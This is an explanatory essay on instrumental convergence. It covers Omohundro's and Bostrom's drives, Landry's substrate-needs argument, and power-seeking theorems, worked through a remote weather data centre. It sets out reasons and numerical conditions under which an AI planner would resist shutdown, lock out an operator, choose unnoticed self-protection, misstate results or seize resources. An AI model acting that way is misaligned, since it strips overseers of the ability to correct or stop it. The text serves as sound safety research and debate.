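# Why systems that must keep existing may tend to maintain themselves and grow

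## What is claimed, and where the claim comes from

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same instrumental goals. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a final goal. Learning Portuguese is an instrumental goal for someone who does it in order to live in Lisbon, and they would probably stop the lessons if the move were cancelled. Staying in existence is a standard example of a convergent goal, because an agent that has been destroyed can rarely work toward anything. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used the idea for about two decades to predict how advanced machines will behave.

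A wider form of the claim also covers systems without goals. According to this version, a system that has effects only while it exists will tend to keep existing, maintain itself and grow, either because it plans to or because people and circumstances push it that way.

Suppose a weather service builds an automated data centre on a remote site where nobody lives, and the centre must issue a forecast every day for thirty years. Its servers, cooling fans, power supply and communications link will all wear out, most of them long before the thirty years end.

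The claim applies to this centre because a useful weather forecast depends on recent observations, so the forecast for a day in year nineteen has to come from a machine that is working in year nineteen. A computer that predicts tides would not need to keep running, because tides follow the moon and the sun closely enough that it could print thirty years of tide tables on its first afternoon.

The claim therefore applies only to systems that must keep existing to be effective. This excludes the tide-table computer, as well as a fuse, which protects a circuit by burning out. A ready replacement also weakens the claim. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* suggests that if two AIs had the same goals, the less capable one might destroy itself to make way for the other. Similarly, if the weather service had a better centre on standby, the forecasts would no longer depend on the old one.

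### Three tendencies, two routes

Self-preservation, self-maintenance and growth can occur separately. Self-preservation means acting to avoid being stopped or destroyed, as when the centre's software blocks an operator who tries to switch it off. Self-maintenance means repairing and replacing one's own parts to keep working, as when a robot arm swaps a dead disk for a new one. Growth means an increase in capacity, meaning the resources, skills and reach a system can use to bring about outcomes. Examples are a second generator, better forecasting code and a workshop that makes spare parts.

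A data centre could be very good at replacing disks and still not resist when an operator cuts the power. It could also run for thirty years on parts from a well-stocked storeroom and never add a server. Self-repair is therefore weak evidence that a system will resist shutdown or expand.

The pressure toward any of these can come from inside the system or outside it. It comes from inside when it arises from the system's own goals and planning. For example, if the software that runs the centre makes plans and its final goal is to get the forecasts out, it can work out that a centre with seized fans issues no forecasts, and order new bearings. The pressure comes from outside when engineers, owners, users or selection supply it, whatever the system itself aims at. If the software is instead a set of fixed scripts with no plans or goals, the bearings still arrive, because the weather service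 has paid for thirty years of forecasts and sends a technician every summer.

Selection is the process by which variants that last longer or are copied more become a larger share of a population. If the weather service ran forty such centres and rebuilt each one that failed using a survivor's design, durable designs would spread even if nobody knew what made them durable.

An inspector could not tell the planner from the scripts by reading the maintenance log. If the weather service lost interest in the site and the technician stopped coming, the scripts would do nothing about it, but a planner would still have its goal.

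### Omohundro, Bostrom and the word "drive"

Stories about harmless tasks with harmful side effects are older than the general claim. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI Laboratory, once suggested that a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, might take over the Earth's resources to build more computers for the job. The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) generalized this kind of story in *The Basic AI Drives*, which predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have drives to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. The paper was published in a conference volume in February 2008, and most later writers cite it by that year.

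Omohundro defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This definition doesn't mention feelings, but the word "drive" may suggest them. Bostrom (2012) objected to the word in *The Superintelligent Will* for that reason, because it evokes an inner tug that willpower can sometimes resist. He noted that we would not normally say people have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, even though filing taxes is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, since it avoids trouble that would interfere with many other goals. The word is still used, and it is safest to read it as meaning only a tendency of behaviour, so that a data centre has a drive to maintain itself if it reliably does so unless someone or something prevents it.

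Experimenters can work with that reading because it concerns behaviour, which they can record. *SurvAIval* (2026), which starts from Omohundro's prediction, sorts self-preservation in AI agents into four forms. An agent may argue openly for an alternative that keeps it running, stall, act covertly (for example, by misstating results), or intervene directly by cancelling the shutdown or copying itself. The study separately rates how far the agent goes toward defeating the outcome people wanted, since an agent can object to its own removal and still carry it out.

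Omohundro starts from the premise that most goals need matter, energy or computation, and that more of these usually allows a better result. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), a later restatement, applies this to a chess robot built to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot would have reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, by a planning argument that needs its own examination. It would also have reason to harden its body, store its data redundantly with error detection, spread that data over several locations, and acquire money and computing power. The robot is idealised, in that it maximises a single score that gives weight only to chess.

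Bostrom put the idea into the form that most philosophers now discuss, the instrumental convergence thesis, and paired it with the orthogonality thesis. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, so a very capable machine might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This would make such machines somewhat predictable, even if their final goals could be almost anything. Bostrom lists five intermediate aims: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and more resources.

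Bostrom's argument for self-preservation covers agents whose final goal extends some way into the future. He concludes that such agents would care about their survival "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions, even if they placed no final value on it. A software agent that can switch bodies or duplicate itself need not protect any particular machine, and Bostrom suggested that for such agents the continuity of the goal might be a key part of survival. For example, the weather service's data centre may not contain one original server by year thirty, but what mattered to the task has survived if the forecasts are still coming out.

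Bostrom also allowed exceptions on growth. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. A biological example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An agent without an efficient way to expand may use more resources in expanding than it gains. But Bostrom thought that a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals would pursue resources without limit under an extremely wide range of final goals.

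The thesis became foundational in research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists many papers that rely on the thesis. For some time, the support for it was mostly informal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares described Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments as intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and set out to formalize them mathematically.

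More recently, philosophers have re-examined Bostrom's wording. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that it joins two claims with the word "implying": that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance to get away with it, because Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even agents that do pursue something may not pursue it to a catastrophic degree, just as most people who want a monthly salary don't want to rule the world.

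The same gap exists for survival. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that an agent may have several final goals, and what helps one need not help the whole set. For example, the data centre's planning software might have two final goals: issuing forecasts and respecting its owner's decisions. If the owner orders a shutdown in year twelve, staying on would serve the first goal and frustrate the second, and one cannot say what the software will do without knowing how it weighs them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the related claim about power contains at least an element of truth but may predict little, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals.

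This is a good objection to assuming that a system will pursue something just because it is useful, but it is weaker against a modest claim about upkeep. Ordering fan bearings conflicts with very few of the other goals people would likely give a weather computer, while resisting its owner conflicts with several.

### Landry's version

Neither Omohundro's 2013 list nor Bostrom's has a separate heading for repair. Omohundro comes closer, with redundant storage and error detection. Forrest Landry, a philosopher who has also designed large software systems for the United States government, starts from repair. He set out the argument in *EP 181 Forrest Landry Part 1*, an interview that The Jim Rutt Show podcast released on March 23, 2023. The show's *Transcript of EP 181* is rough, and neither Landry nor the show has revised it, so the order of the steps is more reliable than the exact wording.

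Landry starts with a thing that continues to exist. Anything physical needs maintenance to last, because its surroundings wear it down. Parts corrode and need replacing, and each replacement is a chance to redesign. Engineers who are tired of constant upkeep will look for a part that corrodes less, and they may also choose one that can do more. The pressure to last and do more can come from within the system or from the people around it. Landry holds that the direction is the same in both cases, since the system is effective only while it exists. Over many rounds of replacement, the process settles on designs that help the system continue, grow, and get better at doing both.

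Landry calls these end states fixed points, a mathematical term for states that a process leaves unchanged once it reaches them. The term applies to designs more than to individual machines. When the weather service replaces its fans with a sturdier model, and some years later replaces the whole centre with a sturdier one, the line moves toward the fixed point. A line is a series of versions in which each replaces the one before, like the successive models of one AI company.

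Rutt, the host, could not see why the language models of the time would have any sense of self-preservation or desire to grow, since they were feed-forward networks, which pass a signal once from input to output. Landry agreed that they have neither. His argument does not depend on desire or consciousness, because owners, engineers and competition can push systems to persist and grow, and designs that fail to last drop out of the population. Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments differ mainly in that they apply only to agents with goals.

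Landry counts continuing to exist as a kind of increase, because a thing that lasts longer acts over a longer time. This makes growth look easier to reach than it is. A data centre that runs for thirty years instead of twenty issues about 3,650 more forecasts, but if it does so with the same servers, code and power supply, its capacity has not grown. Something further has to connect lasting longer with gaining resources, skills or reach. Landry proposes that redesigning parts does this, and whether it is enough depends on the costs of repair and who pays them.

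Landry also draws a far stronger conclusion than the claim about lasting and growing. This larger thesis, called substrate-needs convergence, is that selection pushes self-sufficient machinery toward securing the physical conditions its own parts need. Landry expects those conditions to be deadly to living things. In the interview, Landry says that the process plays out over two or three human generations, and that once it has started it cannot be stopped and no engineering can fix it. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, limits the thesis to machine ecosystems that are fully self-sufficient and persist over time. *The Control Problem*, an essay defending the same thesis, defines "self-sufficient" strictly to mean that the machinery must operate, maintain and produce its own parts with no further help from people. The weather service's data centre is far from meeting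 that definition. It may be able to swap a failed processor, but people in a factory elsewhere helped make the replacement, and they could refuse to send another.

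## How a planning agent comes to protect itself

Suppose the software that runs the weather service's data centre makes plans, and its only final goal is to get forecasts out. Nobody has programmed it to value its own survival. Omohundro, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell have each argued that such a planner would still have a reason to protect itself.

The planner's goal concerns future days. It predicts that fewer forecasts will go out on those days if it stops running, and it finds an action that would make stopping less likely. Because it chooses whichever plan leads to the most forecasts, it takes that action unless doing so would prevent more forecasts than it saves.

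In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk to AI researchers, Omohundro calls a system intelligent if it pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. His example is a chess robot. He argues that because the robot can't play chess when it is off, letting someone turn it off scores very low by its own values, so it will try hard to prevent this. Bostrom adds that an agent tries to be around later because it could then help achieve the goal it has now.

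In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Russell gives the example of a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. He argues that it would want to keep existing because a dead machine cannot achieve its purpose, not because the wish was innate or put there by people. Such a robot would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. This answers the common reassurance that a machine will resist shutdown only if someone programs it to. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that even a robot completely indifferent between life and death in themselves would have to avoid death if death would block its goal.

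All of this assumes a system that compares plans by their results and picks the best. Omohundro expects this because of the expected utility theorem, a result from economics. An agent maximizes expected utility if it scores each possible outcome, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. According to Omohundro, an agent that doesn't behave as if it were doing this can lose resources and get nothing it values in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. Omohundro expects an AI that can rewrite itself to look for such flaws and remove them if the repair doesn't take too many resources.

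Bostrom is more cautious, since an agent may lose little by keeping its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who would exploit them. Philosophers also dispute whether AI systems are well described as maximizers. But the argument for self-preservation doesn't depend on perfect consistency. A planner with muddled preferences about most things could still work out that it can't issue forecasts if its data centre loses power.

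### When a precaution pays

A planner of this kind should take a precaution when

**fall in the chance of a shutdown × value lost in a shutdown > cost of the precaution**

with everything in the same unit, which for the data centre is forecasts.

Suppose the centre is about two and a half years into its thirty-year task and has 10,000 daily forecasts left. The planner thinks there is a 5% chance that the site's only power line will soon fail for good. A second line would remove the risk, but the computers would have to be off for 100 days during installation. Without the second line, the planner expects to lose 500 forecasts on average (5% of 10,000). Installing it would lose only 100, so the planner orders it.

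The planner's choice changes if the weather service would replace a failed centre with another that would issue 95% of the remaining forecasts. A shutdown then loses 500 forecasts instead of 10,000, so the new power line would save 5% of 500, or 25 forecasts on average. Installing it would still mean giving up 100 forecasts, so the planner keeps the old line. The new line would be worthwhile only if the successor would miss more than a fifth of the remaining forecasts.

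The amount of work left matters just as much. On the last day of the thirty years, a shutdown can lose only one forecast, so removing a 5% risk of shutdown is worth a twentieth of a forecast. If the planner has no successor, the second power line stops being worthwhile once fewer than 2,000 forecasts remain, about five and a half years before the end. The planner would therefore protect itself in year three but not in year twenty-nine, even though its goal hasn't changed.

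Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, made a similar point against Russell in a 2019 exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, LeCun said, its self-preservation instinct disappears and you can turn it off. This is right about a single errand, if the robot is sure that it has finished. Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it keeps checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do it will go on checking, so it has a reason to stay on. A small penalty for each check, or a goal of being only reasonably sure, would stop this. Even then, if the task takes thirty years, the robot's reason to preserve itself could last that long.

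Russell contributed a toy decision problem to the exchange. An agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A person has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the person. The agent's best policy is to press the button, which Russell called "a simple mathematical observation". The result holds because pressing the button doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Any precaution that removes a risk without reducing the reward is worth taking, even if the risk is one in a million.

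The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that real precautions usually have drawbacks. People would retaliate against a robot that killed someone, so if an attack raised the robot's risk of being shut down from 1% to 30%, the attack would not be a precaution. Zador added that a robot powerful enough not to worry about retaliation would have many other ways to stay on, such as an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things to avoid. Both seem to be right. The risk of retaliation makes violence a poor choice for most robots in most situations, but it also gives a planner reason to choose whichever form of self-protection has the fewest drawbacks, which could be one that people don't notice.

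The calculation would be the same if the 5% risk came from an operator who might cut the power, and the planner could lock the operator out by giving up 100 forecasts. A planner whose only goal is to make forecasts has no reason to treat an operator differently from a failing cable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built their model around one difference between the two. A person usually has a reason for switching a machine off, so a robot that is unsure what people want can learn from that choice.

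### What the planner has to know

Shutting down a planner makes its goal less likely to be achieved if the goal depends on future events and no substitute would pursue it equally well. This affects what the planner does only if it knows about the threat and has no stronger goal that conflicts with avoiding shutdown.

The planner acts on its own estimate of the risk of being shut down. If the weather service decides to close the site and tells only the technician, that estimate doesn't change, so the planner does nothing. For the planner to protect itself, its model must also include the physical machine it runs on. A planner could model the atmosphere and its own job queue very well without modeling the servers it depends on. It would then predict that forecasts will go out even if someone unplugs those servers.

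Capable systems are more likely to overcome this ignorance. Omohundro expects them to model themselves in detail, because a system that wants to improve its own software must first understand it. Bostrom thinks that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize what would help their goals. So ignorance protects people mainly from weak planners, and it probably won't remain a reliable protection as planners improve.

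LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones, citing the orangutan, a non-social animal that doesn't try to dominate others. The calculation gives some support to a different claim, that an instrumental reason can be almost as strong as the final goal behind it but is more conditional than an instinct. If the planner were certain of a shutdown that would eliminate all 10,000 of its forecasts, it would give up as many as 9,999 of them to prevent it. But it would stop protecting itself once a good enough successor came online, whereas an animal that fears death goes on fearing it after raising its young.

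### How many goals need the agent itself?

Some goals give a machine no reason to preserve its own existence. The tide-table computer has no such reason once it has printed its tables, and a machine with the goal of shutting down safely has a reason to do the opposite. Russell therefore overstated the point when he said, in an interview quoted in the 2019 exchange, that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself.

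The claim that a planning agent will tend to protect itself is easier to defend if it covers only goals that require the agent's own continued operation. Shutdown interferes with such goals by definition, so a critic cannot refute the claim by naming a goal that could still be achieved after the agent is shut down. The critic would have to show that the agent would not notice the threat, that protecting itself would take too many resources, or that it cares more about something else. However, anyone defending this narrower claim also has to show that such goals are common.

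Nobody has counted the goals of each kind, and it isn't clear what a count would mean, since people can make up as many of either kind as they like. It is more useful to ask which goals people are likely to give machines. Many of the long-term jobs people would pay to have a machine do, such as forecasting the weather, guarding a building or balancing a power grid, need some system running the whole time. Fewer need one particular system. A copy of the program with the same goal would usually do as well, so the planner might only need to make sure copies were available.

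A small difference in the goal can change whether the planner protects itself. If it wants forecasts to go out, it gains nothing by surviving once a perfect successor can take over. But if it wants to issue the forecasts itself, the successor doesn't help, and being shut down again means losing 10,000 forecasts. People who asked for a forecasting system would be unlikely to notice which kind they had until they tried to replace it.

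Whether the planner protects itself also depends on how its goal treats partial success. Suppose the goal is an unbroken thirty-year record rather than as many forecasts as possible. A power line that takes 100 days to install would then ruin the goal it was meant to protect, and after the first missed day the planner would have no reason to keep running. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that arguments like Bostrom's depend on an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't adequately support the conclusions about danger. Counting expected forecasts is one simple account that suits the data centre fairly well, but a different goal might need a different one.

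### Useful does not mean pursued

So far the planner has had a single goal. Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that agents can have several, in which case it is not enough to show that self-preservation would help with a wide range of final goals. Thorstad thinks the argument needs a stronger premise, that self-preservation would help with a wide range of sets of goals, and an account of how agents trade one goal off against another. An argument that catastrophe would follow must also show that agents would resist shutdown even when continuing to run would lead to a catastrophe, though a catastrophe would set back many of the goals they might have.

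To include this objection in the calculation, suppose that a planner also has the goal of respecting its owner's decisions, and treats locking out the operator as being as bad as losing some number of forecasts. With a 5% risk of shutdown, the lockout saves 500 forecasts on average and loses 100, so a penalty of more than 400 is enough to prevent it. But if the operator is already reaching for the switch and shutdown is certain, the lockout saves 10,000 forecasts, and the penalty has to be more than 9,900. A planner with a penalty between 400 and 9,900 could therefore respect its owner's decisions for years while shutdown was unlikely, and still lock out the operator once shutdown was certain.

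Thorstad also answers this objection, arguing that a request to shut down changes the situation. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running until somebody objects, and then prefer to stop. The request is evidence that continuing might do serious harm. It also makes continuing disobedient, which an agent that cares about human preferences would count as a reason to stop. If the weather service asks for a shutdown because the centre's storm warnings have become dangerously wrong, a planner that cares about sailors has a reason to comply.

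*Fetch The Coffee!*, an essay responding to the 2019 exchange, offers a related defence. A general-purpose robot has to work out whose coffee the speaker means, how much to bring, and that nobody wants it frozen to avoid spills. The essay suggests it would be odd if a robot that could work all this out on its own concluded that killing someone on the way was fine. Some safeguards might come with the ability to understand the request. A commenter on the essay replied that a system might know exactly what people meant but still aim at something slightly different, such as a faulty stand-in for satisfying requests. It would then use its understanding to pursue the stand-in.

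The best reply to Thorstad, I think, starts from the fact that most additional goals do not compete with self-preservation.

Suppose the centre must also archive climate records and warn ships about storms. It can do these jobs only while it is running, so each gives the planner another reason to prevent a shutdown. The only goals that can weigh against preventing it are those that concern the shutdown itself or the means of preventing it. Builders have to give the system those goals, weight them heavily enough, and make them broad enough to cover any method the planner might find.

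Breadth may be the hardest of these. Omohundro imagines builders who give a system a revulsion to changing its own code. The system might respond by building other agents to run the changed code, since a capable planner treats a barrier as one more problem to solve. Similarly, a planner with a narrow aversion to locking out operators could persuade the weather service that a shutdown would be too risky. A planner that really cared about its owner's decisions would not do this, because misleading the owner would conflict with that goal.

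LeCun thought simple safeguard terms in the objective would be enough, and compared leaving them out to building a car without brakes. Richard Mallah, another participant in the 2019 debate, answered that there are too many caveats to write in one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough. The answer depends on what builders can and will do, so the logic of instrumental goals can't settle it.

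Thorstad's objection still allows the claim that a planner will protect itself if doing so serves its goals better overall. Adding a second power line will usually meet that condition, but locking out the owner is much less likely to.

### Would the planner keep its goal?

An argument that covers thirty years also assumes that issuing forecasts will still be the planner's goal in year nineteen. Omohundro and Bostrom think the planner would act to keep that goal. If a software update were going to replace it with printing tide tables, the planner could predict that no more forecasts would go out, which by its present goal is as bad as a shutdown with no successor. Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist talks into burning books, which would then work against its original goal as well as fail at it.

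Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that drops a goal does not thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. It has not failed at the goal before dropping it, and afterward it no longer has that goal.

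Their example is Ronya, who has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. On Monday night she decides to abandon the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice from a friend. She no longer has the goal by then, so refusing the cake is not a failure to pursue her goals.

The best reply to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* comes from a critic in an online discussion of the paper, who adapts one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic argues that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and is giving up something she needs to get one.

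Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection, which they call the delay objection. They answer that means-rationality allows an agent to set itself up to fail at a goal that it will no longer have when the failure comes. The critic replies that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means to its goal, regardless of when the failure comes or whether the agent still has the goal by then. The critic's view of planning seems more natural. People who save for retirement are acting on what they want now, and it would be strange to say that they could achieve the same thing by arranging not to want a pension.

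Much of the disagreement depends on how an agent scores its future. If the planner judges every future day by its present goal, refusing the update is worth 10,000 forecasts and accepting it is worth none. If it judges each day by the goal it will have that day, 10,000 tide tables might be as good as 10,000 forecasts, so it has no reason to refuse. But as another commenter in the discussion pointed out, it could then score even higher by switching to a goal so easy that it could hardly fail. Such a planner would be of little use to people who want decades of forecasts.

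*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes the standard case, in which an agent that aims only to maximize a score, and is intelligent enough to foresee that an action will change how it scores things, will never choose that action. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a weaker tendency in the same direction. Instrumental rationality biases an agent toward keeping its desires, even if they are picked at random.

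Southan conceded in the discussion that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and is usually instrumentally rational. The paper claims only that abandoning a goal is not irrational, and makes no prediction about what agents will do. The forecast about behaviour therefore still largely holds for planners that judge the future by their present goals. But the paper's claim does count against the view that every rational agent must guard its goals.

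Omohundro and Bostrom both allowed for exceptions. An agent might delete part of its goal if storing that part took more resources than it was likely to be worth. It might also take on a new goal to make a threat or promise believable. For example, an agent that visibly came to value revenge for its own sake could deter attackers who would otherwise have expected it not to retaliate. Bostrom adds that people sometimes change what they value on purpose, as when someone who is not especially fond of children decides to have one, expecting to love it.

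The timing objection may also apply to an agent's survival, not only to its goals. An agent that lets someone destroy it has no goals afterwards, so it also never fails at a goal it still has. If that reasoning excuses Marian for letting her goal lapse, it would seem to excuse the coffee robot for letting someone switch it off halfway to the kitchen. Southan and colleagues could reply that their exception covers only cases where the means is the goal itself. They would then need to explain why losing the goal differs from losing the agent, since the wall stays unpainted either way.

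## What the theorems about options and power prove

So far the planner has had a known goal, such as getting forecasts out, so people could work out how a shutdown would interfere with that goal. Several researchers have asked what one can say about a planner whose goal is unknown. Their theorems build on the observation that a machine usually has several futures to choose from while it is on, but only one once it is off.

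### One way to stop, several ways to go on

Suppose the planner at the data centre can choose any of four futures. It can switch itself off for good, or stay on and spend its remaining years forecasting the weather, archiving climate records or computing tide tables. It picks the future that its final goal ranks highest.

An observer who knows nothing about the goal has no reason to expect any of the four futures to rank first more often than another. Switching off ranks first in 6 of the 24 possible rankings, or one in four, and staying on is best in the rest. If staying on leaves n futures open, switching off is best in one case in n + 1, which is 1% when n is 99.

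This calculation gives survival no special role. Computing tide tables also loses three times in four. Staying on does well only because it covers three futures, while switching off covers one. If the observer also counted switching off as three futures (the site stands empty, becomes a museum, or gets a newer centre), the odds would be even. The result depends both on how the observer divides up the futures and on the observer knowing nothing about the goal.

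### Counting goals in larger worlds

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this for agents that act many times. (Later writers usually date the paper to 2021, when it appeared at a conference.) It uses a Markov decision process, which is a set of states and a set of actions that move the agent between them, sometimes with an element of chance. A goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number. The agent multiplies a reward by a discount rate, γ, for every step of delay, and an optimal agent maximizes the expected total.

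There are infinitely many reward functions, so the paper compares them in groups. Each group contains all the reward functions you can get by shuffling one set of reward values among the states. An action "tends" to be optimal if, in every group, at least as many reward functions make it optimal as make the alternative optimal.

The proof relies on a symmetry in the environment. Suppose an agent can turn left or right on a map. Each side has two places, but the agent can settle in only one of the two on the left, and in either of the two on the right. The right side therefore contains a copy of the left side, plus an extra option. If a goal makes left better, swapping the rewards on the left with their counterparts on the right makes right better. This swap pairs each goal that favours left with a different goal that favours right, so the goals that favour left can never outnumber those that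 favour right.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For an agent in state s,

**POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total achievable from s − reward for being in s)**

where the average is over possible reward functions. The subtraction removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns a total over many steps into an amount per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that is off gets whatever the off state is worth, which is 1/2 on average. An agent that can settle in the better of two states gets 2/3 on average, and with three states it gets 3/4.

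The main result on shutdown covers agents whose only goal is to maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that has shut down can never reach another state, so if it could instead settle in several other states, the best policy for most goals is to avoid shutting down. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the best policy for most reward functions is to avoid an immediate death, even though most of those functions differ greatly from the game's real score.

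This tendency requires foresight. If γ is zero, the agent cares only about the next state, so it ignores the extra option further on. With random rewards, it is as likely to turn left as right. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the forecasting planner had little reason to protect itself when it had little future work to lose.

The theorem also covers much more than survival. It implies that a robot will tend not to end up idling in any particular spot, such as the centre of a room, because there are many other spots. Keeping options open can be benign. A related result suggests that, in a room with a vase, most goals favour not breaking it straight away, because breaking it leaves fewer options.

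The option that offers more power is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the route that offers more power is a detour for most goals. Suppose a long road leads to three places to settle, and a shorter road leads to only two of them. If the three places are equally likely to be the best, the long road offers more power (3/4 against 2/3). But the short road is the better choice two times in three, because the long one is worth taking only when the third place is best.

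### From perfect planners to trained agents

Few real systems act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing one of its settings, such as the reward function, can change which kind of outcome it chooses.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" simplifies Pac-Man to three outcomes: the ghost, a cherry and an apple. If the ghost is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, Pac-Man goes to the ghost and dies. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's sends him to the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's sends him to the apple. Each assignment that leads to death therefore yields two that lead to survival, so he survives under four of the six possible assignments. More generally, if each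 setting that leads to shutdown yields n separate settings that avoid it, at least n settings avoid shutdown for every one that doesn't. The 2021 paper had left open whether more such swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency, and this result shows that they do.

Even some decision-makers that don't plan meet the condition. One that picks among the three outcomes at random survives two times in three. A rule that takes a number from one to six and goes to the ghost only on a one also counts as retargetable. But a rule that always goes to the ghost doesn't, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

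The argument depends on whether the settings change the agent's immediate actions or its eventual outcomes. Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game full of traps, gives the player five actions. Suppose four of them are fatal. An agent that responds only to rewards for the immediate action will usually choose one of the four and die. An agent that responds to rewards for eventual outcomes will usually choose the fifth, because that action leads to most of the possible outcomes. So the argument favours survival only if the agent can connect what it does now with what happens later.

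Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to argue that better training methods will be more retargetable. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, could not learn to leave the first room, so changing the reward would not send it elsewhere. A method that explores the whole level can learn to fetch whichever item has the highest reward. They speculate that sufficiently advanced training will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. This depends on different rewards giving such agents different goals.

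Another gap is that engineers don't choose rewards at random, and an agent may not learn the goal they rewarded. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers every goal that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training. Its example is the game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent whose goal was to get the coin would have behaved the same as one whose goal was to reach the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

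Suppose the data centre's planner receives a shutdown request, which it never did in training. It can switch off or move to a running state that it can visit repeatedly. Its goal gives a reward of 10 for being off and 2 for each visit to the running state, and it expects the equivalent of four visits after discounting. Running is therefore worth 8, so the planner switches off. Swapping the two rewards makes running worth 40 and being off worth 2, so the planner stays on. Both goals fit the training record because training included neither state.

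If the planner can return repeatedly to any of n such states, each goal that favours shutdown yields n goals that favour staying on. So at least n out of every n + 1 goals that fit the training record lead the planner to avoid shutdown.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal in training and that every goal consistent with the training record is equally likely. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent is patient enough, and that no state has a negative reward. If rewards could be negative, the agent might do better by shutting down. Finally, they assume that the new situation never leads back to any state the agent met in training.

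This last assumption probably matters most for engineers. If they trained the planner on shutdown requests and rewarded it for complying, only goals that would lead it to comply in those cases would fit the training record. One could no longer exchange the rewards freely, so the theorem wouldn't apply. It might still apply to a shutdown that looked quite different from the ones in training.

### Why an indifferent agent takes resources

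The theorems about options have little direct bearing on growth. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model growth differently, without counting goals. They divide the world into regions in which an agent can act, and some actions require or produce resources. The agent's score is the sum of the values it assigns to the final state of each region. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the score.

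Suppose the data centre stands beside a river valley, and its planner is indifferent to the valley. The planner may still flood it, because a dam there could power more servers and the planner has no reason of its own to keep the valley dry.

In the model, a "free lunch" is an action plan in a region that yields resources and needs none to begin with. A "cheap lunch" needs some resources at first but later replaces them, as a solar panel eventually generates as much energy as it took to make. If a cheap lunch is available in a region the agent is indifferent to, and uses only resources the agent can spare, then at least one of the agent's best strategies takes resources from that region. This result is weak because another equally good strategy might take none.

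The stronger result is that if the extra resources allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could achieve without any outside resources, every best strategy takes something from the region. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in the region.

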